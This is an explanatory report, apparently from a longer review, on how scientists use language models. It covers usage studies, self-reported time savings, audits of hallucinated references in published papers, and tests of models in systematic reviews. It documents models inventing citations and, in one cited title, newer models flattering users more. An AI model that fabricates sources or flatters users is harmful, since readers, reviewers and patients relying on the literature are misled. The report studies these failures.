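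By contrast, Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists used Gemini mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. To predict a protein's structure or simulate a material, they turned to specialised AI models, which the surveyed scientists used about as much as they used coding assistants. Chatbot records don't include the use of these models, although some of them may contribute more to a discovery than help with writing does.

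Anthropic examined why scientists use Claude more for some tasks than for others. It found that use across fields and tasks tended to be higher where a measure of "theoretical AI capability" was higher. Use did not match the problems researchers call hardest or the tasks they describe as most important for discovery.

How much this finding means depends on the capability measure. A measure of theoretical capability estimates what a model could do with a kind of task, not how well it did when somebody tried. A well-known example is a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) cites that study's estimate that about 80 per cent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models. To produce it, human raters and GPT-4 read task descriptions and judged whether a model could at least halve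 the time each task took without any loss of quality. Ratings like these can be partly circular. If raters think a task suits AI because they know that people already use AI for it, rated capability and use will match even if the models do the task badly.

Even with a perfect measure, the match could have several causes. Scientists may have tried Claude on their hardest problems and given up, or they may never have tried. Some hard problems are physical, such as getting a cell line to grow, and a chatbot can only advise on them. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the Google study found AI less helpful in the laboratory than elsewhere. Counting sessions also gives one that solves a hard problem the same weight as one that tidies a bibliography, so the count shows how much scientists use Claude but little about how much that use matters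 to knowledge.

All three studies fit the same broad pattern, in which scientists mostly use language models for work with text, code and data that the models already do reasonably well. This finding is fairly secure. Three rival companies reached it with different users and categories, so a quirk of one product is unlikely to explain it. The studies could still share a bias, since a log of typed requests will always contain more desk work than laboratory work. But Google's survey, which did not depend on the logs, also supports the finding.

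The exact ranking of tasks is much less certain. Reading comes first in OpenAI's figures, while analysis and coding are prominent in Google's. The companies categorized tasks differently, and a scientist who pays for two models may use one for code and the other for papers.

### Questions supplied, refined and proposed

The OpenAI study has the most detail on research ideas. It found that 68 per cent of its 1,819 scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine them, counting anyone who sent at least three messages on the subject during the study. The scientists sent an average of about 320 scientific messages each, so someone who sent that many could qualify with less than 1 per cent of them. The figure shows how many scientists had tried this use, but not how much they relied on it.

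It is also sensitive to labelling errors. To protect privacy, OpenAI had software label the messages and its researchers saw only the labels, so nobody could check them by hand. Critics raise this limitation in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of a report by *Nature*. Suppose the software wrongly labelled 1 per cent of ordinary messages as being about ideas. A scientist who sent 320 messages and never discussed an idea would get about three false labels on average, and would have a roughly 60 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance would fall below 1 per cent. These error rates are invented, and scientists who sent fewer messages would be less affected. But the example shows that a classifier could be accurate enough to estimate that 28 per cent of messages are about reading, and still exaggerate how many people use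 ChatGPT for ideas.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji also sorted the idea-related messages by what the scientist brought to the conversation:

| What the scientist did | Share of idea-related messages |
|---|---|
| Asked the model to refine an existing idea | about 36% |
| Supplied a specific question for the model to help with | about 35% |
| Asked the model to propose a question | about 23% |
| Could not be classified | about 6% |

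The scientist therefore supplied the starting point in about seven messages out of ten. The 68 per cent is a share of people and the 23 per cent a share of messages, so multiplying them to get 16 per cent does not give the share of scientists who ask ChatGPT for research questions. The true share could be much higher if many scientists asked only once or twice.

The split also changed with the stage of the work. Scientists exploring directions often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. Those developing a specific question usually supplied the question, or an idea for it, and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. So ChatGPT's proposals tend to come early, when they can affect all the later work and when scientists are least likely to record the alternatives.

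Refining an idea can also change it substantially. A scientist might ask a model how to sharpen a question about whether a drug helps patients sleep, and accept its suggestion to study hours slept instead of how rested patients feel. The idea would still seem to be the scientist's own, but the study would measure something else.

More than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, according to 许. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, found this worrying because many journals restrict or forbid the use of AI in peer review. But an author asking for criticism of a draft may send almost the same message as a referee uploading a confidential submission, and only the referee is breaking a journal's rules. It is hard to know how many of these scientists were refereeing without reading their messages.

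### Time saved and time spent checking

OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the scientists, about one in seven. These respondents estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI as they would without it at the same quality. Their estimate was highest for software, where an hour of coding with AI would have taken about two hours and fifty minutes without it. It was about twice as fast for developing ideas and lowest for research management, at 1.35 times.

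Google's survey reached 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Nearly half used some form of AI every day, and on average they reported saving just under seven hours a week. That sounds much more modest than working almost twice as fast, but the two can be reconciled:

hours saved = hours of work done with AI × (speed-up − 1)

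With a speed-up of 1.9, a person who spends about 7.8 hours a week on AI-assisted work would save seven hours. The two surveys could therefore both be right if scientists work with AI for roughly one working day a week. Their other work takes as long as before, so a large speed-up on some tasks can leave the pace of a whole project almost unchanged.

Both figures are guesses, and nobody timed the work. To answer OpenAI's question, scientists have to imagine doing a task to the same standard without AI, which they may not have done for a year. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people judge their own productivity poorly, and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it. Enthusiasts are probably over-represented in the OpenAI sample, so 1.9 is more likely to be too high than too low. The agreement between the surveys' figures is only weak evidence that they are right, because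 people in both could be making the same mistake.

In OpenAI's survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, more than named any other problem. Scientists in Google's survey also reported spending substantial time on verification. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes this as offsetting some of the time saved. If respondents considered only how quickly the model produced a draft or script when they estimated saving seven hours, the real saving is smaller.

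The complaint about checking is more believable than the speed-up. People notice an hour spent hunting for an error, but they can only estimate how much longer the work would have taken without AI. Neither company had a commercial reason to exaggerate the complaint.

In OpenAI's message records, scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. The rate was 38 per cent for writing, and 34 per cent both for research software and for analysing evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. This may be because scientists were more careful where care matters most, or because the models made more mistakes on harder requests.

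Follow-up is a poor measure of checking, though. A scientist can follow up without verifying anything, for example by asking for a warmer tone in a letter. Scientists can also check an answer outside the conversation, by running the code on known data or reading a cited paper, and the log won't show it. The two-thirds of answers that got no follow-up could include the most carefully checked ones as well as those that nobody checked.

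### Untested hypotheses and safer questions

If scientists can propose and refine ideas faster but experiments still take as long, untested ideas should accumulate. Codreanu and colleagues report that scientists described such a backlog of hypotheses, and Gamble writes that "nearly half" said theirs was growing.

Suppose a laboratory thinks of five hypotheses a month and can test four, so its backlog grows by one a month. If a model raises the number of hypotheses to ten and the laboratory still tests four, the backlog grows by six a month. The laboratory gains from the model only if the best four of ten are better than the best four of five, and if its members can identify them before running the experiments. A backlog could therefore mean that the laboratory has more choice, or that it has many plausible suggestions nobody had time to reject.

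Google's survey cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it measured people's impressions of the backlog, and a list may seem longer just because a chatbot has written it down. The finding also suits Google more than it may first appear to, since saying that science now lacks experiments implies that AI has supplied enough ideas worth testing, which no one established. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which drew on conversations with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, had argued that the biggest question for policymakers was how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Still, one would expect a bottleneck in the laboratory, given Hall's account and the kinds of work that language models do well.

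The forecasts in OpenAI's survey fit it too. Respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Half thought it would take four to seven years with AI, and about 22 per cent thought three years or less. Among mathematicians and statisticians, who seldom need a laboratory, 31 per cent gave the shortest estimate, compared with 10 per cent of engineers. The survey covered 250 people in about seven fields, so the percentages for each field come from small groups. Of all respondents, 98 per cent expected at least some acceleration, but they had chosen to join an AI programme, so this is weak evidence.

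The scientists in Google's survey also reported a shift toward safer questions. This is potentially the most important finding in the three studies, because it concerns what science investigates rather than how quickly. But the evidence is weak, since it rests on respondents' perceptions and people may disagree about what makes a question safe. The same respondents said that AI gave them more insights from other fields, which would tend to widen their choice of questions. Both could be true if scientists borrow a method from a neighbouring field and apply it to a problem they are confident of solving.

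The models may not be the only cause of any such tilt. The backlog could also produce one, because a laboratory with ten hypotheses and time to test four may choose those most likely to work, and it now has more of them to choose from. Scientists may also prefer such ideas anyway. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that 6,749 scientists who rated AI-generated ideas valued probability over novelty and favoured ideas that resembled their own. Bik worries instead that models will lead many scientists to the same popular topics. That should eventually appear in publication records, whereas a tilt that leads each laboratory to its own safe question might not.

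### From the answer to the paper

None of the three studies measured how many AI-suggested ideas reached a paper. Chris Liao, who co-wrote the OpenAI study, told *Nature* that this and the wider effect of such ideas remain important open questions. Of the 68 per cent who discussed ideas with ChatGPT, some may have built a project on a suggestion and others may have used none. The records look the same in both cases. They also don't show whether the ideas scientists adopted were correct, or whether the scientists would have thought of them anyway.

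Evidence from outside the companies comes from published papers. Bianchini and Coroama studied 117,211 articles published in the journal *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025, using statements that list each author's contributions under 14 standard headings, such as "conceptualization" and "software". After ChatGPT's release, the number of team members taking part in a given activity fell below its earlier trend, particularly for conceptualization, carrying out the research and writing. Each person also did a narrower range of tasks and overlapped less with colleagues. These changes occurred mainly in newly formed teams and were much smaller in teams whose members had all worked together before.

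This is consistent with some scientists now talking ideas through with a model instead of a co-author. If so, the change matters even when the model proposes nothing, because a co-author who helped form the idea might have objected to it. But Bianchini and Coroama did not know which teams had used a model. They compared the periods before and after November 2022, and other things also changed in those years. For example, most pandemic restrictions on how teams could meet and work ended.

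Connecting scientists' messages to their manuscripts would require both from the same project. Sehgal and colleagues matched online study participants' donated ChatGPT histories to the studies those people had completed. Scientists could similarly donate a project's chat history along with its early notes and successive drafts, so that a reader could see when an idea first appeared and whether it survived. Labelling another half a million messages could not show this. The work would be slow and cover perhaps a few hundred projects, and the volunteers would again be unusual.

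## References to papers that do not exist

A hallucinated reference in a published paper often shows that a model's answer ended up in the paper, which usage records don't show. The paper's author probably took the reference from a model, and nobody looked up the source. Such references are fairly easy to test for, since it's enough to check whether the cited paper exists. Several teams that published audits in 2026 found that false references have become much more common since 2023, but their estimates of how common differ by a factor of more than twenty.

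### How models invent references

A model writes a reference as it writes anything else, by adding one probable piece at a time. If a paper is famous, its first author and year make one title far more probable than any other, and the model usually gets it right. For an obscure paper, which may appear only two or three times in the training text, many titles are about equally probable. The model picks one, then adds a journal and page numbers to match.

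Many false references contain some true details. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) describes one that gave the correct title, conference and identifier of a real paper but attributed it to three prominent researchers who had not written it.

To find out when models cite papers that do not exist, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in three databases (*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*). Of these citations, 42 per cent failed the check, and the failure rate ranged from 11 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 57 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

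These figures overstate how much the models invented. Naser scored each citation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a database record, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Of the citations that failed, 58 per cent scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search looked up 75 citations from that range and classified 71 as real. Counting the whole range as real lowers the overall hallucination rate from 42 to 17 per cent, and no model's rate then exceeds 24 per cent. Only 6 per cent of the failed citations bore no resemblance to any known publication.

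The failure rate was 74 per cent when Naser asked for recent and influential work, and 55 per cent for seminal and foundational work. Both rates are above the overall 42 per cent, so they must describe only part of the data, but all ten models did worse on recent work. The rate also varied by field, from 27 per cent in language processing and AI to 50 per cent in structural engineering, where less of the literature is freely available online. Someone looking for the newest papers in a small field is the most likely to get false references, and probably also has the most use for a model's suggestions.

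Naser also asked the models similar questions without requesting references, and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that asking for citations causes the fabrication. In practice, it is not always clear whether a request calls for citations. Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, told *National Business Daily*, a Chinese newspaper, that a chatbot added a false reference to a commentary while polishing it. Topaz missed the reference when checking the citations, but a journal editor noticed it.

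A model seldom invents the same reference twice, because each invented reference is one of many equally probable ones. Naser used this to build a filter. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5 per cent matched a real paper, compared with 87 per cent of those that two models produced and 96 per cent of those that three or more produced. When Naser asked one model the same thing three times, 89 per cent of the titles that appeared at least twice were real, but only 29 per cent of those that appeared once.

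The filter works best with unrelated models, because models from the same family tend to suggest the same papers. It also discards real papers that only one model suggested, which are probably the less famous ones. Looking a title up in a database is a more direct test, and took Naser's software about a second.

Newer models invent far fewer references. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study that repeated well-known tests on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest almost never cited nonexistent works. But papers take months to write and publish, so audits of published work mostly reflect older models.

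### Counting only the excess

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for false ones. The papers came from three preprint archives, where authors post papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles.

Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index of two large databases of academic papers. This matched 95.1 per cent of references. Many of the others were not academic works, or had titles that the software had misread. A language model removed the entries that did not look academic, which left 2.33 per cent unmatched. A second attempt at extracting the titles reduced this to 1.54 per cent. Zhao and colleagues then searched Google Scholar for the rest. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match, or consistent evidence that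 several papers had cited a work with that title.

Before that last step, the unmatched references still numbered about 1.7 million, and many of them were real. Databases leave out some small journals, and authors have always made mistakes in titles. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not try to decide which individual references were false. They measured how many went unmatched before language models were popular and counted only the increase, much as Kobak and colleagues did with unusual words:

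hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before LLMs

If 1.0 per cent of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.4 per cent in 2025, the estimated share of false references in 2025 would be 0.4 per cent, or 400 in every 100,000. Nobody could say which 400 of the 1,400 unmatched references were false.

| Source | Main fields | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
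|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The four monthly estimates add up to about 12,700. Zhao and colleagues' data stop in August, but if the trends continued until December, the total for 2025 would be 146,932. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, a figure they estimated from a 10 per cent sample of its papers.

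The method assumes that ordinary mismatches stayed as common as before. If they had risen by 0.1 percentage points in PubMed Central, perhaps because databases had become slower to add new papers, that would account for more than a third of the estimate for that source. But such a change is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The unmatched share was fairly stable in all four sources until late 2022. On arXiv, false references were also more common in papers whose wording suggested heavier use of a model.

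Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The software checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as a match. A false reference can also pass the Google Scholar step if several papers have already copied it.

### Fewer papers than independent errors would reach

A false reference rate of 0.39 per cent sounds tiny, but papers cite many works. The arXiv papers average 30 references each. If each reference had an independent 0.39 per cent chance of being false, the share of papers with at least one would be:

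1 − (1 − 0.0039)³⁰ ≈ 0.11

So about 11 per cent of papers would contain false references. Almost all of these would have only one or two, and fewer than one paper in 100,000 would have four or more. The table compares this prediction with the actual rise in the share of papers with unmatched references.

| Source | References per paper | Papers affected if errors were independent | Rise in papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Rise in papers with at least 50% unmatched |
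|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 30 | 11% | 3.6 points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 81 | 16% | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
| SSRN | 64 | 71% | 7.4 points | 2.02 points |
| PubMed Central | 51 | 13% | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

In every source, the rise in lightly affected papers is much smaller than independent errors would produce. The comparison is rough because the observed changes may cover more than August 2025, and because a paper that already had an unmatched reference for ordinary reasons cannot become newly affected. But even if 1.54 per cent of references had gone unmatched all along, independent errors would have raised the arXiv share by about seven points, twice the rise that Zhao and colleagues observed.

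False references must therefore cluster, with several in some papers and none in most. This would be expected if only some authors let a model supply part of a reference list. An editor who finds one false reference has good reason to check the others in that paper. Topaz told *National Business Daily* about an article in a cancer journal in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

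The typical affected paper has a few false references in an otherwise normal list, and papers with mostly false references are rare. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched barely rose outside SSRN, so they conclude that a few very bad papers do not account for the problem. They suggest that models produce a mixture of real and invented references, and that authors accept some of each without checking.

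### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Authors who cite nonexistent papers tend to be less experienced. Zhao and colleagues found that by 2022, last authors whose papers contained such references had published less than others in their field: 62 per cent fewer papers on arXiv, 73 per cent fewer on SSRN and 27 per cent fewer in PubMed Central. Nonexistent references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team. Newcomers know less of the literature and are less likely to notice that a paper does not exist, and a solo author has no co-author to catch the mistake.

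By 2025 these authors had largely caught up. Their output grew about twice as fast as that of the comparison group on arXiv and three times as fast on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models may help inexperienced or careless researchers produce many inaccurate papers. But researchers with few papers in 2022 may have been early in their careers, when output tends to grow quickly. The comparison matched papers by field and date but did not match authors by career stage, so it cannot show how much of the growth came from using a model.

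On arXiv, the names in false references were 22 per cent less likely than those in real ones to match a known author. The authors they did match had, on average, 69 per cent more publications and 58 per cent more citations than those named in comparable real references, and the share with male names was 6.4 percentage points higher. Some of these matches could be accidental, since a common name is more likely to match someone who publishes a lot. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this by accepting a match only when the citing paper was close in subject to the author's work.

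The preference for famous scientists matters more in real references, which are far more numerous, than in false ones, where the credit does a famous scientist little good. Zhao and colleagues found signs of it in the real references of papers that also contained false ones. These leaned toward productive and highly cited authors. The researchers who wrote those papers may just have preferred famous work, but the models Naser tested had a similar tendency when nobody was choosing among their suggestions. The real papers that each model suggested had a median of at least 359 citations, and for some models the median was above 1,000, whereas the typical paper in these fields has between 50 and 100. A researcher who finds literature this way will read more of the papers that are already widely read.

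### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz's experience with the chatbot led to a second large audit, which Topaz and colleagues published as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They screened 2,471,758 open-access PubMed Central articles published between January 2023 and February 2026. Software and a language model selected references whose titles seemed to match no existing publication, and human reviewers then checked the results. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 articles, out of 97.1 million references checked.

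The number of fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 articles in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. One in 2,828 articles contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Review articles, which summarise earlier research, had a higher rate than other articles, at 16.7 per 10,000 compared with 10.6. In the interview, Topaz describes these figures as numbers of fabricated references, but they are probably numbers of affected articles, because they fit the study's overall average of 11.4 affected articles per 10,000 and not its average of 16.4 fabricated references. Reviews have longer reference lists, and if these were 57 per cent longer than those of other articles, that alone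 would explain the difference in either case. Topaz also suggests that researchers use models more when they have a large literature to summarise.

Both audits found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days a biomedical paper takes to get through a journal. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues saw similar timing in preprints, which appear soon after submission. They suggest instead that authors began to rely on models for references only when AI search tools and research assistants became available.

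### Why the two audits differ more than twentyfold

Zhao and colleagues give rates per reference and Topaz and colleagues give them per article, but the two can be compared because articles in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each. At a rate of 0.27 per cent, 10,000 such articles would contain nearly 1,400 false references. In their *Lancet* audit, Topaz and colleagues found 56.9 per 10,000 articles, about one twenty-fourth as many, even though they measured several months later, when false references should have been more common. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 false references for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of articles.

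Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team examined. According to Practical Neurology, the *Lancet* audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each paper it lists. An invented reference would usually lack this number, unless the model had also generated a fake one or software had linked the reference to the wrong paper. The audit may therefore have excluded most invented references.

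A rough calculation suggests that false references among those left unchecked could explain the difference between the two audits. The team checked 97.1 million of the over 125 million references in the articles, leaving about 11 unchecked per article. If 1.2 per cent of those were false, the two audits would agree.

The teams also counted differently. Topaz and colleagues counted only references that looked fabricated when considered one by one. They estimated that about 91 per cent of these were fabricated, but did not estimate how many fabricated references they had missed, so their *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues counted the whole increase in unmatched references, which would include any rise in ordinary errors. Their figure is probably closer to the true number, but is more uncertain in both directions.

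### Audits checked by hand

Two smaller audits support the higher estimate, at least in computing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software found at least one suspicious reference in 2,950 papers, and the researchers themselves then searched for the cited works. They confirmed at least one false reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28 per cent) and 275 from 2025 (2.59 per cent). At the last conference of 2025, the share was 3.7 per cent.

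Sakai and colleagues' 2025 figure is about twelve times the share of articles that Topaz and colleagues found for the same year, even though they checked only references that seemed to cite a computational linguistics venue or arXiv. False references are more common in computer science than in medicine, which explains part of the difference. But Zhao and colleagues found that the arXiv rate was only about one and a half times the PubMed Central rate, so the field probably does not explain all of the difference.

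Denny and colleagues examined 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. They searched by hand for 464 suspicious ones and confirmed that 30 were false. These appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the field's largest conference, the number of false references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3 per cent of papers had at least one. These numbers are small, and one 2025 paper contained seven of the 30 false references.

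They found that only 13 of the 30 references were complete inventions. The other 17 combined a real title with false authors, and some also had the wrong venue or year. The two large audits looked for titles that do not exist, so they would probably have missed all 17. If biomedical papers have a similar mix of errors, even the estimate by Zhao and colleagues leaves out many references that a model got wrong.

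### What moderators and journals let through

Volunteer moderators at arXiv, helped by software, decide whether submissions are suitable for the archive. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and found that by August 2025 about 2.2 per cent of the references in them were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted papers. Because most manuscripts are accepted, an estimated 78.8 per cent of hallucinated references still got through. The moderators were not looking for false references but rejected many of the affected papers anyway, which suggests that such references tend to accompany other faults.

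Journals do not seem to catch many more. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained. This figure is uncertain because the method cannot identify which unmatched references are false, and a real paper with a garbled title would also survive. It covers only preprints that were eventually published, after editors and usually referees had read them. More prestigious journals offer limited protection. The top tenth of journals by impact had the lowest rate and the bottom tenth the highest, with no clear trend in between.

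When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, 98.4 per cent of the articles that cited nonexistent papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

### When a false reference matters

None of these audits measured how many false references support a claim that anyone relies on, so they show how common the errors are but not how much harm they do. If an author cites a nonexistent paper to show that a disease is common, and it is, the error wastes readers' time but doesn't change the conclusion. If the false reference is the only support for a safe dose, or for the number a calculation starts from, the conclusion may be wrong.

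The greatest worry is in medicine, where review articles inform systematic reviews, which inform treatment guidelines. Topaz fears that fabricated references will pass along this chain. People who extract data from studies by hand should often catch these references, because they have to obtain each study first and would find that it does not exist. But the claim that a fabricated reference supported could spread further if later authors cite the review for it without checking the original source.

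Most false references probably matter mainly as a sign that nobody checked them. An author who cites a paper that doesn't exist cannot have read it, and a reader may reasonably wonder what else in the article went unchecked. But a false reference doesn't prove that the author used a model. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent computational linguistics paper that had its own entry in Google Scholar and that other papers had cited, so an author could have copied the reference from there. They argue that a false reference should not lead to automatic punishment, and that conferences accepted most of the affected papers for their substantive contributions.

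Publishers are getting stricter about fabricated references. Denny and colleagues report that arXiv has proposed long bans for authors who submit them, and that some computing education venues may reject such papers without review. Sabine Kleinert, who oversees research integrity at *The Lancet*'s journals, says in an interview (林, 2026, *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*) that the journals will reject a manuscript with inappropriate hallucinated references even after accepting it.

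### Would automatic checking solve it?

*The Lancet*'s journals already use software to look for references that they cannot verify in existing databases, but Kleinert says the tools do not reliably catch realistic false references. False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Only one in ten of the papers flagged by Sakai and colleagues' software contained a false reference. Checking only papers with four or more suspicious references would have raised that share to about three in four, but would have found just 59 of the 295 affected papers.

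Some references appear to be wrong only because the database records are wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the records of a major computing publisher. In 229 cases, the most common type, the reference in the published paper was correct and the publisher's data were wrong. One record had split the surname "Chesñevar" in two because of the "ñ". Automatic rejection would punish many authors for such errors. It would be better to send flagged references back to authors before review, as Denny and colleagues recommend, because an author who has read a paper can easily show that it exists.

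Such checks could remove most references with invented titles, and perhaps many with invented authors, but they would not make authors read what they cite. An author who learns that a reference is false can ask a model for a real paper on the same subject and cite it without reading it. The new reference would pass all these checks even if the paper does not support the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than invented references and much harder to detect. Moderators and referees would also lose one of the few visible signs that an author had not checked the work.

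## Systematic reviews carried out with language models

A systematic review answers a question, such as whether a drug works, by gathering all the relevant studies according to a protocol fixed in advance, so that other people can repeat it. When language models help with a review, the papers they work with are usually real, but a model can miss a relevant paper, misread one or overstate its findings. Checking that the papers exist does not reveal these errors.

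Reviewers first search databases. Two or three of them then screen the results, often tens of thousands of titles and abstracts, and read the promising papers in full. They extract data from the papers they keep and synthesise the evidence. If they combine the numbers statistically, the synthesis is called a meta-analysis. In medicine the whole process typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*.

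A language model can do part of the work at each stage of a systematic review. In the search, it writes the database query or suggests papers directly. For screening, it receives the reviewers' criteria with each abstract and answers "include" or "exclude". For extraction, it reads the full paper and fills in a form. For synthesis, it drafts the conclusions.

### Searches that return different papers

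In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) compared four widely available AI tools with a librarian's search of three databases. Each run collected up to 20 papers. When Kudelka asked for papers in ordinary language, the tools often returned too few, gave faulty publication details and overlapped little with the librarian's list. Boolean queries, which join search terms with words such as "and" and "or", produced more records that a reader could trace, but results still varied between repeated runs.

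A search that returns different papers each time undermines a review even if every record is correct. Suppose ten sound trials have tested a drug, and five of them found that it works. One search returns four of those five and one of the others, and the next returns one of those five and four of the others. The two searches point to opposite conclusions. A reader who repeats the search and gets different papers cannot tell whether the reviewers left something out or the tool changed its answer. Reviewers could also repeat a search until they liked the results. Publishing the list of papers would let others check how the reviewers used them, but not whether the search was thorough.

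AI tools also search only part of the literature. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at Texas A&M University's medical library, told The New Republic that they lack access to some databases but give users a false sense of having searched everything.

Reviewers can avoid much of this by searching conventional databases and using the model only afterwards. Most tests of screening and extraction work this way, so even their best results don't show that a model can search reliably.

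### Five models on epidemiological reviews

The most detailed of these tests, *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), used software called AgentSLR to run five models through the stages of a review. The researchers compared the results with those of epidemiologists at Imperial College London, who had been reviewing the literature on dangerous diseases such as Ebola, Lassa fever and Zika. The data included 3,808 records of epidemiological parameters, such as the share of patients who die, and screening decisions on 16,248 articles.

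They scored most tasks with a measure called F1, which combines precision, the share of a model's selections that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct items that it selects:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a database contains 10 relevant papers, and a model selects 12 papers, 9 of them relevant. Its precision is 9/12, or 0.75, its recall is 9/10, or 0.90, and its F1 is 0.82. A model that selects only 3 papers, all relevant, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.30. The ordinary average of these two values is 0.65, but the F1 is only 0.46, because a low value on either measure lowers F1 sharply.

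| Task | Best model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening titles and abstracts | Kimi K2.5 | 0.77 |
| Screening full papers, after people had screened the abstracts | gpt-oss-120b | 0.87 |
| Extracting details of outbreaks | GPT-5.2 | 0.84 |
| Extracting details of mathematical models of disease spread | Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 | 0.68 |
| Extracting epidemiological parameters | GPT-5.2 | 0.59 |

No model averaged more than 0.67 across the three kinds of extraction. Results were generally weak except for outbreaks, which the researchers could test on only two diseases.

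Screening is easier than data extraction because it requires only a yes-or-no decision on each paper, based on the reviewers' criteria. To extract data, a model must work out how many separate results a paper contains, find each value and match it to the right group of people. For example, a paper might report that 40 per cent of all patients in an outbreak died, and 60 per cent of those over 45, and cite an earlier outbreak in which 70 per cent died. A model that recorded 60 per cent as the death rate for all patients would be wrong, even though that figure appears in the paper. Epidemiologists who inspected the output found that the software sometimes failed to distinguish a paper's new findings from earlier work it cited.

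Six epidemiologists compared a sample of the records extracted by gpt-oss-120b with the original papers and judged 77 to 83 per cent of the details accurate, depending on the kind of data. The same model's F1 for parameters was only 0.54. The figures can differ this much because the epidemiologists rated only records that the model had produced, whereas F1 also counts the results it missed. They considered most of its records about mathematical models irrelevant. For parameters and outbreaks, they rated the software close to usable under moderate supervision.

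F1 gives equal weight to missed papers and false alarms, but in a review a missed paper is usually worse, because a reader can remove a wrongly included paper but may never come across a wrongly excluded one. When gpt-oss-120b did all the screening, it kept 81 per cent of the relevant papers. When people screened the abstracts and it screened only the full papers, it kept 92 per cent. When it skipped the abstracts and read every full paper without human help, it kept 89 per cent, up from 81 per cent, but it let in more irrelevant papers and cost more.

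The researchers estimated that a review took 20 hours with this model and 385 hours of human work without it. Paying more for a model did not reliably improve the results. GPT-5.2 cost $1,348 per disease and gpt-oss-120b cost $14, but their average scores were almost the same.

### Better screening with newer models

Models released since then do very well at screening. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on three topics in materials science. All five proprietary models had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.93 on every topic. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of relevant papers a model accepts and the share of irrelevant ones it rejects. At the speed and price they measured, GPT-5.6 Sol could screen 10,000 abstracts in about three and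 a half minutes for $41, while a person would need about 83 hours.

Even when these scores are high, a model can miss important papers. GPT-5.6 Sol's balanced accuracy was 0.94 for papers on a method of extracting lithium. Judging by its other scores on this topic, it accepted almost no irrelevant papers but missed about one relevant paper in eight. That estimate probably depends on a handful of papers, because relevant ones were so rare (the model found 15 among 2,533), but missing even one study can matter a great deal in a small field.

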